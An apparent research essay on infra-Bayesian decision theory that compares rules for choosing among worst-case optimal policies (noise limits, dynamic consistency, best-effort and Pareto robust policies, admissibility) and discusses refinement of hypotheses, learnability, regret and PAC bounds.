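A similar objection came up in the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post about an agent that needs to know what would happen if it took an action it is almost certain not to take. Probability theory gives no answer if the action has probability zero. One remedy is for the agent to explore by taking a random action now and then. According to the post, this fails when another party predicts the agent but can't tell when it will explore.

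One reader called exploration "a hack" and argued that good decisions should not require a trembling hand. The reader wanted a theory based on the natural uncertainty of an agent that is still thinking and does not yet know what it will do. Another reader asked why almost all bandit algorithms explore. The answer was that exploration in a bandit gathers information for later rounds, while in a one-shot problem it only makes the counterfactuals well defined.

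This version of the objection has little force against Kosoy's proposal, because the definition never requires her agent to take a random action. The noise affects only the hypothesis used for planning, and it disappears in the limit. Noise in the real environment would not help in the same way. Matolcsi shows in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that a policy can keep taking a bad action as long as the observations alternate most of the time, so a few random interruptions would not make it stop.

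Kreps's objection is stronger, because the explanation for the noise affects which policy survives. If the noise represents a faulty sensor, independent slips on each turn are a reasonable model. If it represents doubt about the law, a single draw from ν fits better, and ν should describe what the agent expects if the law is false.

An agent with real doubts may not need a trembling-hand limit, since it can include those doubts in its prior. Matolcsi describes a classical case in which the agent considers only oblivious environments, and at least one environment with positive prior weight gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. That environment serves the same purpose as the trembles, so a policy that minimizes average loss over the prior never takes a dominated action.

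Unlike such a prior, the limit never gives up any part of the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a policy raises the worst-case loss by 0.01 but reduces the expected loss by 0.5 if the law is false. An agent with a 5% doubt accepts this trade, because 0.95 × 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 0.5. In the limit, the doubt goes to zero and the agent refuses. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much the agent trusts its law.

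Doubt of an unspecified kind justifies rejecting few policies. *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) examines which strategies rational players can rule out if they have slight doubts about each other's payoffs. They can discard weakly dominated strategies once. After that, they can discard only strongly dominated ones, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. By this standard, π′ would survive under maximal ignorance, because some allowed environments reward b after p, so π* does not dominate it. Rejecting π′ requires a more specific assumption about the noise.

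When the agent can see the state, it may not need noise to reject π′, since working backwards rules that policy out. Working backwards doesn't settle the hiker's choice, where the tie occurs in a single turn. The agent also can't use this method in the same form when states are hidden, since it can't tell which state to plan from.

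## What other rules choose among worst-case optimal policies?

Working backwards is one of several ways to choose, without adding noise, among policies with the same worst case. Two small tests show how these ways differ. The first is the choice under maximal ignorance between π*, which always takes a, and π′, which takes b right after every p. The second is a single choice between x and y, where Murphy can pick either of two events. The losses are as follows.

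| | Good event | Bad event |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 |

Both choices have a worst-case loss of 1, so y is optimal under the minimax rule, even though it never does better than x. With noise, if chance picks the event with probability ε and gives the good event any positive weight w, the worst-case loss of x falls to 1 − εw while that of y stays at 1, so y is no longer optimal.

### Solving the problem again after every history

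One way to remove π′ is to require a policy to be worst-case optimal from every point onwards, instead of only from the start. Under maximal ignorance, Murphy can do anything after any history, so the agent always faces the original problem again. Counted from the current turn, always taking a has a worst-case loss of 1. Taking b now has a worst-case loss of at least 1 + 0.1 · (1 − γ), or 1.01 at γ = 0.9, because Murphy can show q from then on. The earlier p, which offset the extra loss from b in the original calculation, no longer counts. The agent therefore takes a after every history.

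This rule is stricter here than the noise limit, which does not determine what the agent would do after its own deviations. But it does not affect the choice between x and y, because with only one decision there is no later point at which to solve the problem again.

To solve the problem again after a given history, the agent has to know what Murphy can still do. In a supra-MDP, the current state and action determine this. With a general set of distributions, the agent has to update the set, and researchers disagree about how. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) studies people with Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin preferences who rank their plans again whenever they learn something. Their rankings are *dynamically consistent* if a plan that will be at least as good as another, whatever the person learns next, is already at least as good now. The paper identifies the sets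 of distributions for which the rankings are dynamically consistent.

The theorem is that this holds exactly when the set is rectangular and the person updates each distribution in it separately by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one member's predictions about the next observation with other members' predictions about what follows always gives a member of the set. The theorem assumes that every distribution in the set gives every possible history a positive probability.

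Epstein and Schneider show what happens otherwise, using Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or green ones. This time the agent knows that between 15 and 45 balls are blue. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is green. One bet wins if the ball is red or green, and another wins if it is blue or green. The bets' worst-case chances of winning are as follows.

| | Red or green | Blue or green |
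|---|---|---|
| Before the agent hears anything | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After it hears that the ball is not green | 2/5 | 1/3 |

If the ball is green, both bets win. The agent therefore starts out preferring the bet on blue or green, although it will like the bet on red or green at least as much whatever the announcement. If it waits for the announcement and solves the problem again before choosing, it bets on red, and the chance of winning that it could guarantee from the start falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it can toss a coin to choose between the bets, it does so and guarantees 7/12, which is still less than 2/3. So unlike a noise limit, solving again can lead to a policy that was not optimal for the original problem when that problem isn't rectangular.

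One remedy is to enlarge the set just enough to make it rectangular. The chance that the ball is not green can then vary independently of the chance that a non-green ball is red. The worst-case probability of red or green stays at 1/2, while that of blue or green falls to 4/9, so the agent prefers red or green from the start. But the enlarged set includes a distribution in which the ball is red with probability 5/9, although the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that the enlargement reverses an intuitive preference. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings but natural in much of macroeconomics and finance, where modelers often specify beliefs one step at a time.

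Whether the set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular.

In Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's robust control models, the agent updates differently. It begins with all distributions within a certain distance of a reference model. When new information arrives, it keeps only those that are now no further from the reference model than the worst distribution for its original plan. The distributions it considers later therefore depend on what it planned earlier.

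### Policies that no other policy dominates

Another kind of rule compares policies across all the allowed environments, including those that Murphy would not choose. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) consider policies that depend only on the current state. Each environment is a transition function, which fixes the transition probabilities for the whole run. One policy *strictly dominates* another if its expected return is at least as high under every allowed transition function and higher under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy strictly dominates it. They propose using a policy that is both worst-case optimal and best-effort.

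In its main example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every turn in a good state and nothing in a bad one. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability ξ and a second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and the agent never leaves the bad state, so all policies tie. For every other value of ξ, the second action is better, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that policy gives an expected total reward of about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always taking the first action.

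The choice between x and y has the same structure. x strictly dominates y and every random mixture of the two, so x is the only best-effort choice.

Operations researchers use the same idea under another name. In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, Iancu and Trichakis (2014) apply it to linear problems in which someone must make a decision, such as how to divide money among investments, before knowing the uncertain quantities. A worst-case optimal solution is *Pareto robustly optimal* if no other solution does at least as well for every allowed value of those quantities and better for some. The name comes from economics, where an outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off; here, the allowed values take the place of people.

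Iancu and Trichakis report that, in experiments on portfolio optimization, inventory management and project management, Pareto robustly optimal solutions had a "significant potential upside" compared with those from classical robust methods. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, wrote in its prize citation, *Dan Iancu and Nikos Trichakis*, that the solutions offer this upside "at no extra cost or downside". The worst case does stay the same, but a Pareto robustly optimal solution can still do worse than another solution in some other case. For example, the hiker's sunscreen and umbrella are both Pareto robustly optimal, but sunscreen is worse in drizzle.

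In statistics, an undominated rule is called *admissible*. If a problem has only one minimax rule, that rule is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would also be minimax. When several rules tie, a minimax rule can be inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed in 1956. Suppose someone measures d unrelated quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, and wants estimates that minimize the expected total squared error. Using the measurements themselves as the estimates is minimax, and the expected total squared error is d whatever the true values are.

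If d is 3 or more, the estimator that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 has a smaller expected error than the unadjusted measurements, whatever the true values are. It multiplies every measurement by the same factor, 1 − (d − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten quantities, the unadjusted measurements have an expected error of 10. The James–Stein estimator has an expected error of 2 if all the true values are zero, and its error approaches 10 as they move far from zero. Both estimators have the same worst case, as x and y do.

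### Dominance does not remove π′

The best-effort criterion keeps π′, because maximal ignorance allows environments that reward taking b. In one such environment, the first observation is p. After p, taking b produces another p and taking a produces q, and every observation after the first q is also q. π* then sees a single p and has a total loss of γ. π′ keeps producing p by taking b and has a total loss of 0.1γ. At γ = 0.9, the losses are 0.9 and 0.09, so π* does not dominate π′.

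No other policy dominates π′ either. Under maximal ignorance, every deterministic policy has a possible environment in which any policy that acts differently after a history that can occur has a higher expected loss. Every deterministic policy is therefore undominated, even always taking b, which has a worst-case loss of 1.1. So the dominance criterion doesn't rule out any deterministic policy that the minimax rule keeps.

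Admissibility in statistics is a similarly weak condition. An estimator that ignores the data and always gives 7 is admissible, because no other estimator has zero error when the true value is 7. But dominance is easier to establish in most statistical problems, because the estimate has no effect on the data. If the agent's actions also had no effect on the data, π* would lose 0.1·γ·f less than π′ in every environment, where f is the discounted share of turns with p, and would therefore dominate π′.

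Whether one policy dominates another can therefore depend on how the model connects the effects of different actions. Abate and colleagues motivate their criterion with a drone flying in uncertain wind, which doesn't depend on how the drone flies. A supra-MDP has a separate credal set for each action, so it also allows environments in which the wind changes with the drone's choices. The paper's framework is more flexible because an uncertainty set can link the actions available in the same state, as in the example with ξ and 2ξ, where the second action is always twice as likely to succeed as the first. If the set for each state required p to be equally likely after a and after b, π* would dominate π′.

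### How to find a best-effort policy

Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is both worst-case optimal and best-effort whenever the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others. They use Zorn's lemma, a general result about ordered sets, but the result can also be proved more directly. Given a probability distribution with positive weight on every region of the set of allowed transition functions, we choose a worst-case optimal policy with the highest average return. Any policy that strictly dominated this one would also be worst-case optimal. Because returns change continuously, the dominating policy's advantage under one transition function would extend to nearby ones, so it would have a higher average return, which contradicts the choice.

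In a linear problem, a single distribution in the interior of the allowed set can replace the average. If one solution dominates another, its advantage is a linear function that is never negative on the set, and such a function cannot be zero at an interior point unless it is zero everywhere. So a worst-case optimal solution that does best at an interior point is undominated. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the theory to some nonlinear problems but assumes the objective is linear in the uncertain quantities. Expected losses meet this assumption because they are linear in mixtures of environments.

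The algorithm in the best-effort paper works without weights, in up to three steps:

1. Robust value iteration, the repeated calculation that solves the equation for V, finds the worst-case optimal actions in every state.
2. If several policies remain, a second run finds those with the highest return in the best case. If only one policy achieves it, no other worst-case optimal policy can dominate it, because none matches it in that case.
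3. If there is still a tie, the algorithm compares derivatives. In each state, it keeps the actions for which the state's value rises fastest as its transition probabilities move away from the worst case. If necessary, it then makes a similar comparison at the best case.

The second run at most doubles the running time, since it has fewer actions to consider. Computing the derivatives requires solving a system of linear equations for every state and action, which takes on the order of |S|⁴·|A| operations for |S| states and |A| actions.

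Abate and colleagues tested these steps on grids where an agent tries to reach a goal in as few moves as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. For every direction, the agent can choose between an action with a known chance of slipping and one whose chance is no higher and may be lower. Both have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing decision processes, mostly kept whichever optimal action came first in the model file. It chose the best-effort action in 21% to 23% of states when that action came second, and in 85% to 90% when it came first.

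Adding the best-case step raised this to 100% in every test. With 10,000 states, it added about 6 seconds to a running time of 49 to 55 seconds. A second set of tests used grids with 900 states and the paper's unoptimized program. In those tests, the best-case step increased the time from about 163 seconds to 274, while the derivatives alone increased it to only about 172. The grids were built to contain ties, so the tests don't show how often ties occur in practice.

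The derivative step can fail, although the paper presents the algorithm as complete. Suppose a traveller can take either of two equally long routes to a bridge that is open with an unknown probability u between 0 and 1. One route always reaches the bridge. The other goes through a tunnel that is open with an unknown probability v, also between 0 and 1. Crossing the bridge is worth 1. Ignoring discounting, which is the same for both routes, the expected returns are u and u·v. Both are 0 in the worst case and 1 in the best, but the route without the tunnel strictly dominates the other.

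The derivatives measure only how a state's value responds to that state's own transition probabilities. The traveller decides only at the fork, where nothing is uncertain. Both routes therefore have a derivative of zero, and the algorithm may return the one with the tunnel. Choosing the route with the higher average return, as in the argument above, would avoid this.

The best-case step can also be used as a rule on its own. It chooses x over y, and it chooses π*, whose best-case loss is 0, over π′, whose best-case loss is 0.1γ. But it compares policies only in their worst and best cases. For example, a policy could use b only after a p that came directly after a q. Each b still follows a turn in which p saved 1, so the worst-case loss is 1. The policy never uses b if it sees only p, so its best-case loss is 0. It therefore ties with π* in both cases, even though it repeatedly wastes 0.1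 when the observations alternate.

### When these rules agree with the noise limit

In a supra-MDP with uniform noise in every turn, the noise limit also meets the requirement of solving again, at least after histories that the agent's own actions can produce. Noise gives each such history a positive probability, whatever Murphy does. If a policy had a bad plan after one of them, a better plan would lower its overall worst-case loss, so the policy would not be optimal with noise. In the limit, the plan after each such history is optimal for the original problem from that point on. The noise limit can also break ties that solving again leaves in place, as with x and y.

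When the agent makes a single choice among finitely many options and Murphy can choose any of finitely many events, an optimal choice is undominated exactly when it is a noise limit for at least one set of positive weights. The reason is the same as for undominated equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. This equivalence can fail over several turns, since π′ is undominated but noise in every turn rules it out.

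They can also differ in a single turn if the noise produces events that the law rules out. Suppose a hiker's law allows storms and sun but no snow, and the losses are as follows.

| | Storm | Sun | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boots | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Sandals dominate boots across the environments the law allows. But under uniform noise over all three kinds of weather, the average loss is about 0.67 for sandals and 0.37 for boots, so only boots are robustly optimal. Dominance assumes that the law is true, while this kind of noise also allows for the possibility that it is false.

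The table compares the rules on the two tests. The last row covers limits under noise drawn once from ν, which have the lowest average loss under ν among the worst-case optimal policies.

| Rule | Removes π′ | Removes y | Uses weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving again after every history | Yes | No | No |
| Best-effort, Pareto robust optimality, admissibility | No | Yes | No |
| Best result in the best case | Yes | Yes | No |
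| Limit of noise in every turn | Yes | Yes | Yes, but any positive weights give these results |
| Limit of a single draw from ν | Depends on ν | Yes | Yes |

None of the three rules without weights can settle the choice between sunscreen and an umbrella, because there is nothing to solve again, neither option dominates the other, and both have a best-case loss of 0. Every random mixture of the two is also undominated. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* notes that Pareto efficiency in general offers "only imperfect guidance" because so many options usually qualify. To choose, the hiker must judge how likely sun is compared with drizzle. A prior over the uncertainty set would express this kind of judgement, but Abate and colleagues leave its use to future work.

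## Why may a hypothesis and its refinement share no optimal policy?

All these rules choose among policies that are optimal for a single law. But a law and its refinement can both be true and share no optimal policy, which is why Kosoy withdrew her requirement for learning algorithms. Refinement still preserves every guarantee about losses.

### What carries over to a refinement

If law Q refines law P, Murphy has fewer environments to choose from under Q, so a policy's worst-case loss cannot be higher:

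E_Q(π) ≤ E_P(π) for every policy π.

Let V_P be the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can guarantee under P, and let V_Q be the smallest under Q. Since the inequality holds for every policy, V_Q ≤ V_P. Therefore, if an agent uses the vaguer law to compute a bound on its loss, that bound still holds if the more specific law is true.

This is useful when a detailed model is too large to work with. Suppose the tigers' habitat is either well or poorly connected. If managers do nothing, the chance of extinction is 8% a year when the habitat is well connected and 20% when it is poorly connected. Management reduces the chance to 6% in both cases. This gives a Markov decision process with three states (well connected, poorly connected and extinct), in which the habitat can switch between the first two with fixed probabilities.

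A conservation group that doesn't want to model the habitat can merge the two living states into one, called "extant". Gelb's construction does this for each action in three steps:

1. Collect the next-state distributions of all the states that were merged.
2. Add every mixture of these distributions, which makes the set convex.
3. Replace the detailed next states with the merged ones.

For the action of doing nothing, the first step gives extinction chances of 8% and 20%, and the mixtures give every value in between. The result is the tiger supra-MDP described earlier.

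The mixtures are necessary because someone who sees only that the tigers are extant doesn't know the state of the habitat. If the history so far makes a well-connected habitat 75% likely, the chance of extinction without management is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 20%, or 11%. This chance depends on the history, but Murphy's choice from the interval can depend on it too. The detailed process, seen through the merged states, is therefore one of the environments that the coarse model allows.

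With one transition left, doing nothing has a loss of at most 0.20 in the coarse model, and the same bound holds in the detailed process. The argument assumes that the merged states have the same losses. If the losses differ, the coarse model's bounds remain valid as long as it uses the highest one.

Merging states by averaging gives no such guarantee. With equal weights, the average extinction chance is 14%, so the averaged model predicts a loss of 0.14 for doing nothing, but the loss is 0.20 if the habitat is poorly connected. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the value of a weighted-average model can be arbitrarily far above or below the original value. If the merged model uses intervals of probabilities instead, the original value always lies between its worst-case and best-case values. To use a policy from the merged model, the agent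 takes the action it prescribes for the merged state that contains the current state.

*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses intervals in the same way. Its algorithm ranks the states by their estimated values and picks, within the intervals, the transition probabilities that are worst for that ranking. It then runs one round of ordinary value iteration with these probabilities, updates the ranking and repeats. The resulting policy achieves at least the computed lower bound on value in every process that fits the intervals.

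### Why optimality does not carry over

The example with observations p and q, where q has a loss of 1 and b a loss of 0.1, proves that a law and its refinement can share no optimal policy. Kosoy gave no proof of this when commenting on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*.

Let P be maximal ignorance, and let Q be the refinement under which b always yields p and a always yields q. Under Q, the agent loses 0.1 each time it takes b and 1 each time it takes a, and its choice does not affect later turns. An optimal policy therefore always takes b, for a total loss of 0.1.

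Under P, Murphy can show q in every turn. If a policy takes b in the first turn with probability β, its worst-case loss is then at least

1 + 0.1 · (1 − γ) · β.

Always taking action a guarantees a loss of 1, so an optimal policy for P must have β = 0. An optimal policy for Q must have β = 1, so P and Q share no optimal policy, even if the agent can randomise.

The guarantee from P still holds under Q. Always taking a loses at most 1 under P and exactly 1 under Q. But this is a poor result under Q, because the agent could have lost only 0.1.

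The disagreement can be small if the agent can correct its first choice. For example, a policy could take b until q follows b, and then take a forever.

| Policy | Worst-case loss under P | Loss under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 1 |
| Always b | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| b until it fails, then a | 1 + 0.1 · (1 − γ) | 0.1 |

The third policy is optimal for Q and falls short of the optimum for P by 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.001 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a prior over the two laws would prefer this policy to always taking action a unless the prior gave P a very high weight, above about 98.9% at γ = 0.9.

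No such compromise exists if the first choice is irreversible. Suppose the first turn has no loss, and a leads to a loss of 0.5 in every later turn. b leads either to Heaven, where the loss is 0 in every later turn, or to Hell, where it is 1. Under the vague law, Murphy chooses where b leads, so a is optimal because the worst case for b is Hell. Under the refinement, b leads to Heaven, so b is optimal.

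If the agent takes b with probability β, its loss exceeds the optimum by 0.5γβ under the vague law and by 0.5γ(1 − β) under the refinement. These two excesses add up to 0.5γ, so every policy's loss exceeds at least one of the two optima by at least γ/4. This gap doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1.

### Which refinements cause a conflict?

A refinement can cause a conflict only if it lowers the best achievable worst-case loss. Let π be any optimal policy for P. Then

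V_Q ≤ E_Q(π) ≤ E_P(π) = V_P.

If V_Q equals V_P, all four quantities are equal, so π is also optimal for Q. P and Q can therefore lack a shared optimal policy only if V_Q is strictly smaller than V_P. In the example with p and q, V_P is 1 and V_Q is 0.1.

In that example, always taking a is the right response to an environment that shows q whatever the agent does. Q excludes this environment, so the agent no longer needs to guard against it. If a refinement of maximal ignorance still allowed this environment, no policy could guarantee a loss below 1, and every optimal policy for P would remain optimal.

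The tiger problem is a second example. With one transition left, managing is optimal for the original interval, but doing nothing becomes optimal if the group learns that the extinction chance without management is exactly 8%. Learning that the chance is between 17% and 20% would change neither the optimal choice nor the guarantee. The best guarantee, 0.16, comes from managing, and it improves only if the upper end of the interval falls below 16%.

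When the process never ends, the answer also depends on the discount rate. With the same illustrative losses, the total losses are as follows.

| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing every year | 0.274 | 0.416 |
| Never managing, chance between 8% and 20% (worst case) | 0.444 | 0.643 |
| Never managing, chance exactly 8% | 0.242 | 0.419 |

At γ = 0.8, the group should manage under the vague law and do nothing under the specific one. At γ = 0.9, managing is optimal under both. Once γ exceeds 25/28 (about 0.893), the later years matter enough that reducing the extinction chance from 8% to 6% outweighs the yearly loss of 0.1.

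### Agreement without noise, conflict with it

Adding noise does not resolve these conflicts. With noise in every turn, a robustly optimal policy is also optimal for the original law, so two laws that share no optimal policy share no robustly optimal policy either. Noise can even create a conflict between laws that share an optimal policy.

Kosoy's comment illustrates this by comparing π*, which always takes a, with π′, which takes b right after every p. Kosoy says π′ is robustly optimal for some refinements of maximal ignorance, and suggests that taking b might cause p to appear instead of q.

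Taken literally, this is the law Q, and π′ is not even optimal for it. Under Q, π′ takes a, observes q, and so takes a again. It never observes p, so it never takes b, and it loses 1 when it could have lost 0.1.

The example works if the effect of b depends on the previous observation. Let Q′ be the law under which taking b right after p yields p, and the observation is q in every other case, including the first turn. Without noise, p never appears under Q′, so both policies take a and see q in every turn, for a total loss of 1. No policy does better, so both are optimal for Q′, as they are for P.

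Now add uniform noise of size ε to every turn. The chance of p becomes 1 − ε/2 if the agent takes b right after p, and ε/2 otherwise. The best action depends only on the last observation:

- After q, the agent's action has no effect on what comes next, so a is better by 0.1.
- After p, the expected loss in the current turn is 0.1 + ε/2 for b and 1 − ε/2 for a. Taking b also makes it more likely that the agent will see p and have the same opportunity again.

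For every ε below 0.9, b is therefore the better action after p, which makes π′ optimal. The total losses under noisy Q′ are:

- π*: 1 − ε/2
- π′: 1 − ε/2 − γε(0.9 − ε) / (2(1 − γ + γε))

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the two laws rank the policies in opposite orders.

| Law, with noise | π* | π′ |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.9545 |
| Q′ | 0.95 | 0.7605 |

All four losses approach 1 as ε goes to zero, but the order within each row stays the same. So π* is robustly optimal for P but not Q′, and π′ for Q′ but not P. At ε = 0.001, π′ is better than π* by about 0.004 under Q′ and worse by 0.000045 under P. The advantage is much larger because a single slip can start a long run of p under Q′.

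Every deterministic policy is robustly optimal for some similar refinement of maximal ignorance. The refinement uses an environment that shows p as long as the agent has followed the policy, and q forever once it has deviated. If noise affects only the observations, following the policy has an expected loss of at most 0.1 + ε/2 per turn, while deviating leads to an expected loss of at least 1 − ε/2 in that turn and every later one. Following the policy is therefore best for every ε below 0.9. This holds even for the policy of always taking b, which is not optimal for P.

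### Why fully specified environments do not have this problem

Matolcsi's two environments with Heaven and Hell swapped also share no optimal policy. But only one of them can be true, so the agent never has to be optimal for both.

The same holds for any two environments that differ after some history that at least one of them can produce. After that history and some action, they give different probabilities for the next observation, and the true environment can match only one of them. If two environments differ only after histories that neither can produce, every policy has the same expected loss in both, so they have the same optimal policies.

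*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies models that assign a set of distributions over observations to each action, and notes that several models can be true of the same environment. If each set contained only one distribution, any two true models would be identical.

Appel and Kosoy also need a way to measure how well one set can imitate another. For sets Ψ and Φ, they take the distribution in Ψ that is hardest to approximate with a member of Φ, and measure its distance from the closest member:

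D(Ψ → Φ) = the maximum over μ in Ψ of the minimum over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This measure depends on direction. In the tiger example, let D be the difference between two extinction chances. The distance from "exactly 8%" to "between 8% and 20%" is 0, because the interval contains 8%. The distance in the other direction is 0.12, because the interval also contains 20%, which is 0.12 away from 8%. An extinction rate of 8% fits both laws, while a rate of 20% would refute the specific one. Between two single distributions, the distance is the same in both directions and is 0 only if they are equal.

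Kosoy and Pathak encounter the same asymmetry in their work on robust bandits. In their linear model, each hypothesis restricts the average outcomes to a subspace. If the adversary always stays within a smaller subspace of the true one, the learner cannot tell the two apart. They consider this harmless, because the learner doesn't need to know about directions the adversary never uses. The learner may therefore settle on an action that suits the smaller subspace but would be a poor choice if the adversary used the whole true subspace.

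## Can a learning algorithm be required to reach a robustly optimal policy?

An agent rarely knows at the start which laws are true, so it needs a policy that learns. Kosoy wanted to require such a policy to end up behaving like a robustly optimal one. The usual requirement in infra-Bayesian learning theory is weaker because it concerns only regret.

### Learnability

A class of laws is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one policy π_γ for each discount rate γ, such that for every law Λ in the class

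R(π_γ, Λ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The policy may depend on γ, because longer experiments can be worthwhile for an agent with a longer future, but it must not depend on Λ, because the agent doesn't know which laws are true.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that any class of bandits with credal sets is learnable. The proof uses a learner that mostly takes the action with the lowest average loss so far but never stops exploring. Let x be the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss, V. Whatever Murphy does, the average loss from x settles at V or below. The learner mostly stops taking any other action once its average loss rises above that of x, so in the long run the learner's overall average loss can't exceed V.

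Murphy can still deceive this agent, but only by first giving it low losses. In the bandit where action X loses at most 0.31 per turn on average and Y can lose 1, suppose Y loses nothing for 1,000 turns and then loses 1 every turn. The agent stays with Y for at most about 450 more turns, by which time its average loss over the whole period has reached 0.31, no more than the worst case for X.

More generally, Kosoy proved that any class of supra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable if they are *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. This condition excludes traps. The two environments with Heaven and Hell swapped are not communicating, and that pair is not learnable because every policy has a regret of at least γ/2 in one of them.

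If a class is learnable, a Bayesian agent can learn it. Suppose the class has countably many laws, each with a positive prior weight, and the agent minimizes the weighted sum of its worst-case losses. This also minimizes the weighted sum of its regrets, because the best achievable loss under each law doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Some family of policies learns the class, so the minimum weighted sum of regrets goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. The agent's regret under a law with weight w is at most this sum divided by w, so it also goes to 0. Matolcsi points out that such policies are usually too hard to compute, and therefore prefers theorems that apply to every low-regret algorithm.

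### Regret and the number of mistakes

An agent with low regret can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Kosoy contrasted this with converging to the exact optimal policy, a goal that she said reinforcement learning researchers study under the name "sample complexity". Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) measures this by counting the turns in which the agent is not near-optimal. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent makes no more than a certain number of mistakes larger than ε.

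*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows how PAC and regret guarantees are related for an agent that repeats a task over many episodes. In episode k, the agent's policy falls short of the best possible expected reward by Δₖ. The regret after T episodes is the sum of the Δₖ, while a PAC bound limits the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds ε.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake of size 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none in between. After a million episodes it has made 1,000 mistakes, so its average regret is only 0.001, but the mistakes never stop. Dann and colleagues warn that in medicine, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. Now suppose another agent stops learning when its policy is 0.04 short of the best one. If only shortfalls larger than ε = 0.05 count as mistakes, this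 agent makes no more of them, but its regret grows by 0.04 in every episode.

They also prove that, for small ε, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear expected regret and finitely many ε-mistakes in every two-action bandit. Suppose the actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and the algorithm stops trying the second action after a limited number of tries. If the second action instead paid with probability 0.7, those few tries might by chance look just as bad. The algorithm would then stop trying the better action and lose an average of 0.1 per episode forever. To keep its expected regret sublinear, it has to try both actions infinitely often.

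An algorithm can avoid this if it is allowed to fail altogether with a small probability δ. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm *Uniform-PAC* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps the number of ε-mistakes below a polynomial in 1/ε for every ε at once. Δₖ then goes to 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. If the number of mistakes grows no faster than 1/ε², regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

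Their own algorithm, UBEV, has this property. Many existing algorithms lack it because they add a bonus that grows with the total number of episodes to each action's estimated value, so even an action that has done badly eventually gets another try. In UBEV, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried that action in that state, so it stays the same while the action goes untried, and the agent can abandon the action for good.

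Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the hot stove, because a rich enough prior always includes some way that touching it could help. An agent that wants low expected regret therefore has to keep checking whether it does.

Counting mistakes would not rule out an agent that touches the stove because the weather has improved. Under maximal ignorance, the policy π′, which takes b right after every p, is as optimal as π*, which always takes a. An agent that follows π′ forever therefore makes no mistakes at any level of ε. This is why Kosoy needed her algorithm to converge to a *robustly* optimal policy.

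### What would convergence mean?

She first proposed that a learning algorithm should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis. She said that this requirement is strictly stronger than a bound on regret. She didn't define convergence, and whether she was right depends on the definition.

Suppose first that the discount factor γ stays fixed and the agent's behaviour approaches the robustly optimal policy over time. This does not give a useful bound on regret. At γ = 0.9, an agent could waste its first 1,000 turns, which carry almost all the weight in the discounted total, and behave perfectly from then on.

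Suppose instead that the agent departs from the robustly optimal policy in only a small discounted share of turns, and that this share goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. In a bandit with credal sets, this bounds the regret. If the losses in a turn span a range of M and the share is at most f, the regret is at most M·f. But when there are traps, a small share doesn't guarantee a small regret. An agent that goes to Hell in the first turn can follow the optimal policy in every later turn and still have a regret of γ. Kosoy's claim therefore seems to need an assumption that mistakes are reversible.

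Her second proposal was that the algorithm should converge to the robustly optimal policy for a hypothesis whose distance from the true one goes to 0. This would suit a learner that estimates probabilities from data, since its estimates are never exactly right. It also excludes fewer policies. In the earlier example, a hiker chooses between sunscreen and an umbrella when Murphy can send a storm. If the law required sun with a probability of at least 0.001, sunscreen would be the only optimal choice, and if it required drizzle with that probability, the umbrella would be. Both laws are close to the original one and approach it as the required probability is lowered to 0. An agent could therefore meet the second requirement with either choice, whatever weights the noise gives to sun and drizzle.

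### The conjecture about Bayes-optimal policies

Kosoy conjectured that the "robustly Bayes-optimal policy" converges in this way, or at least whenever convergence is possible. She did not define this policy either. By analogy, it should be a limit of policies that minimize the weighted sum of worst-case losses when every law in the prior has a little added noise.

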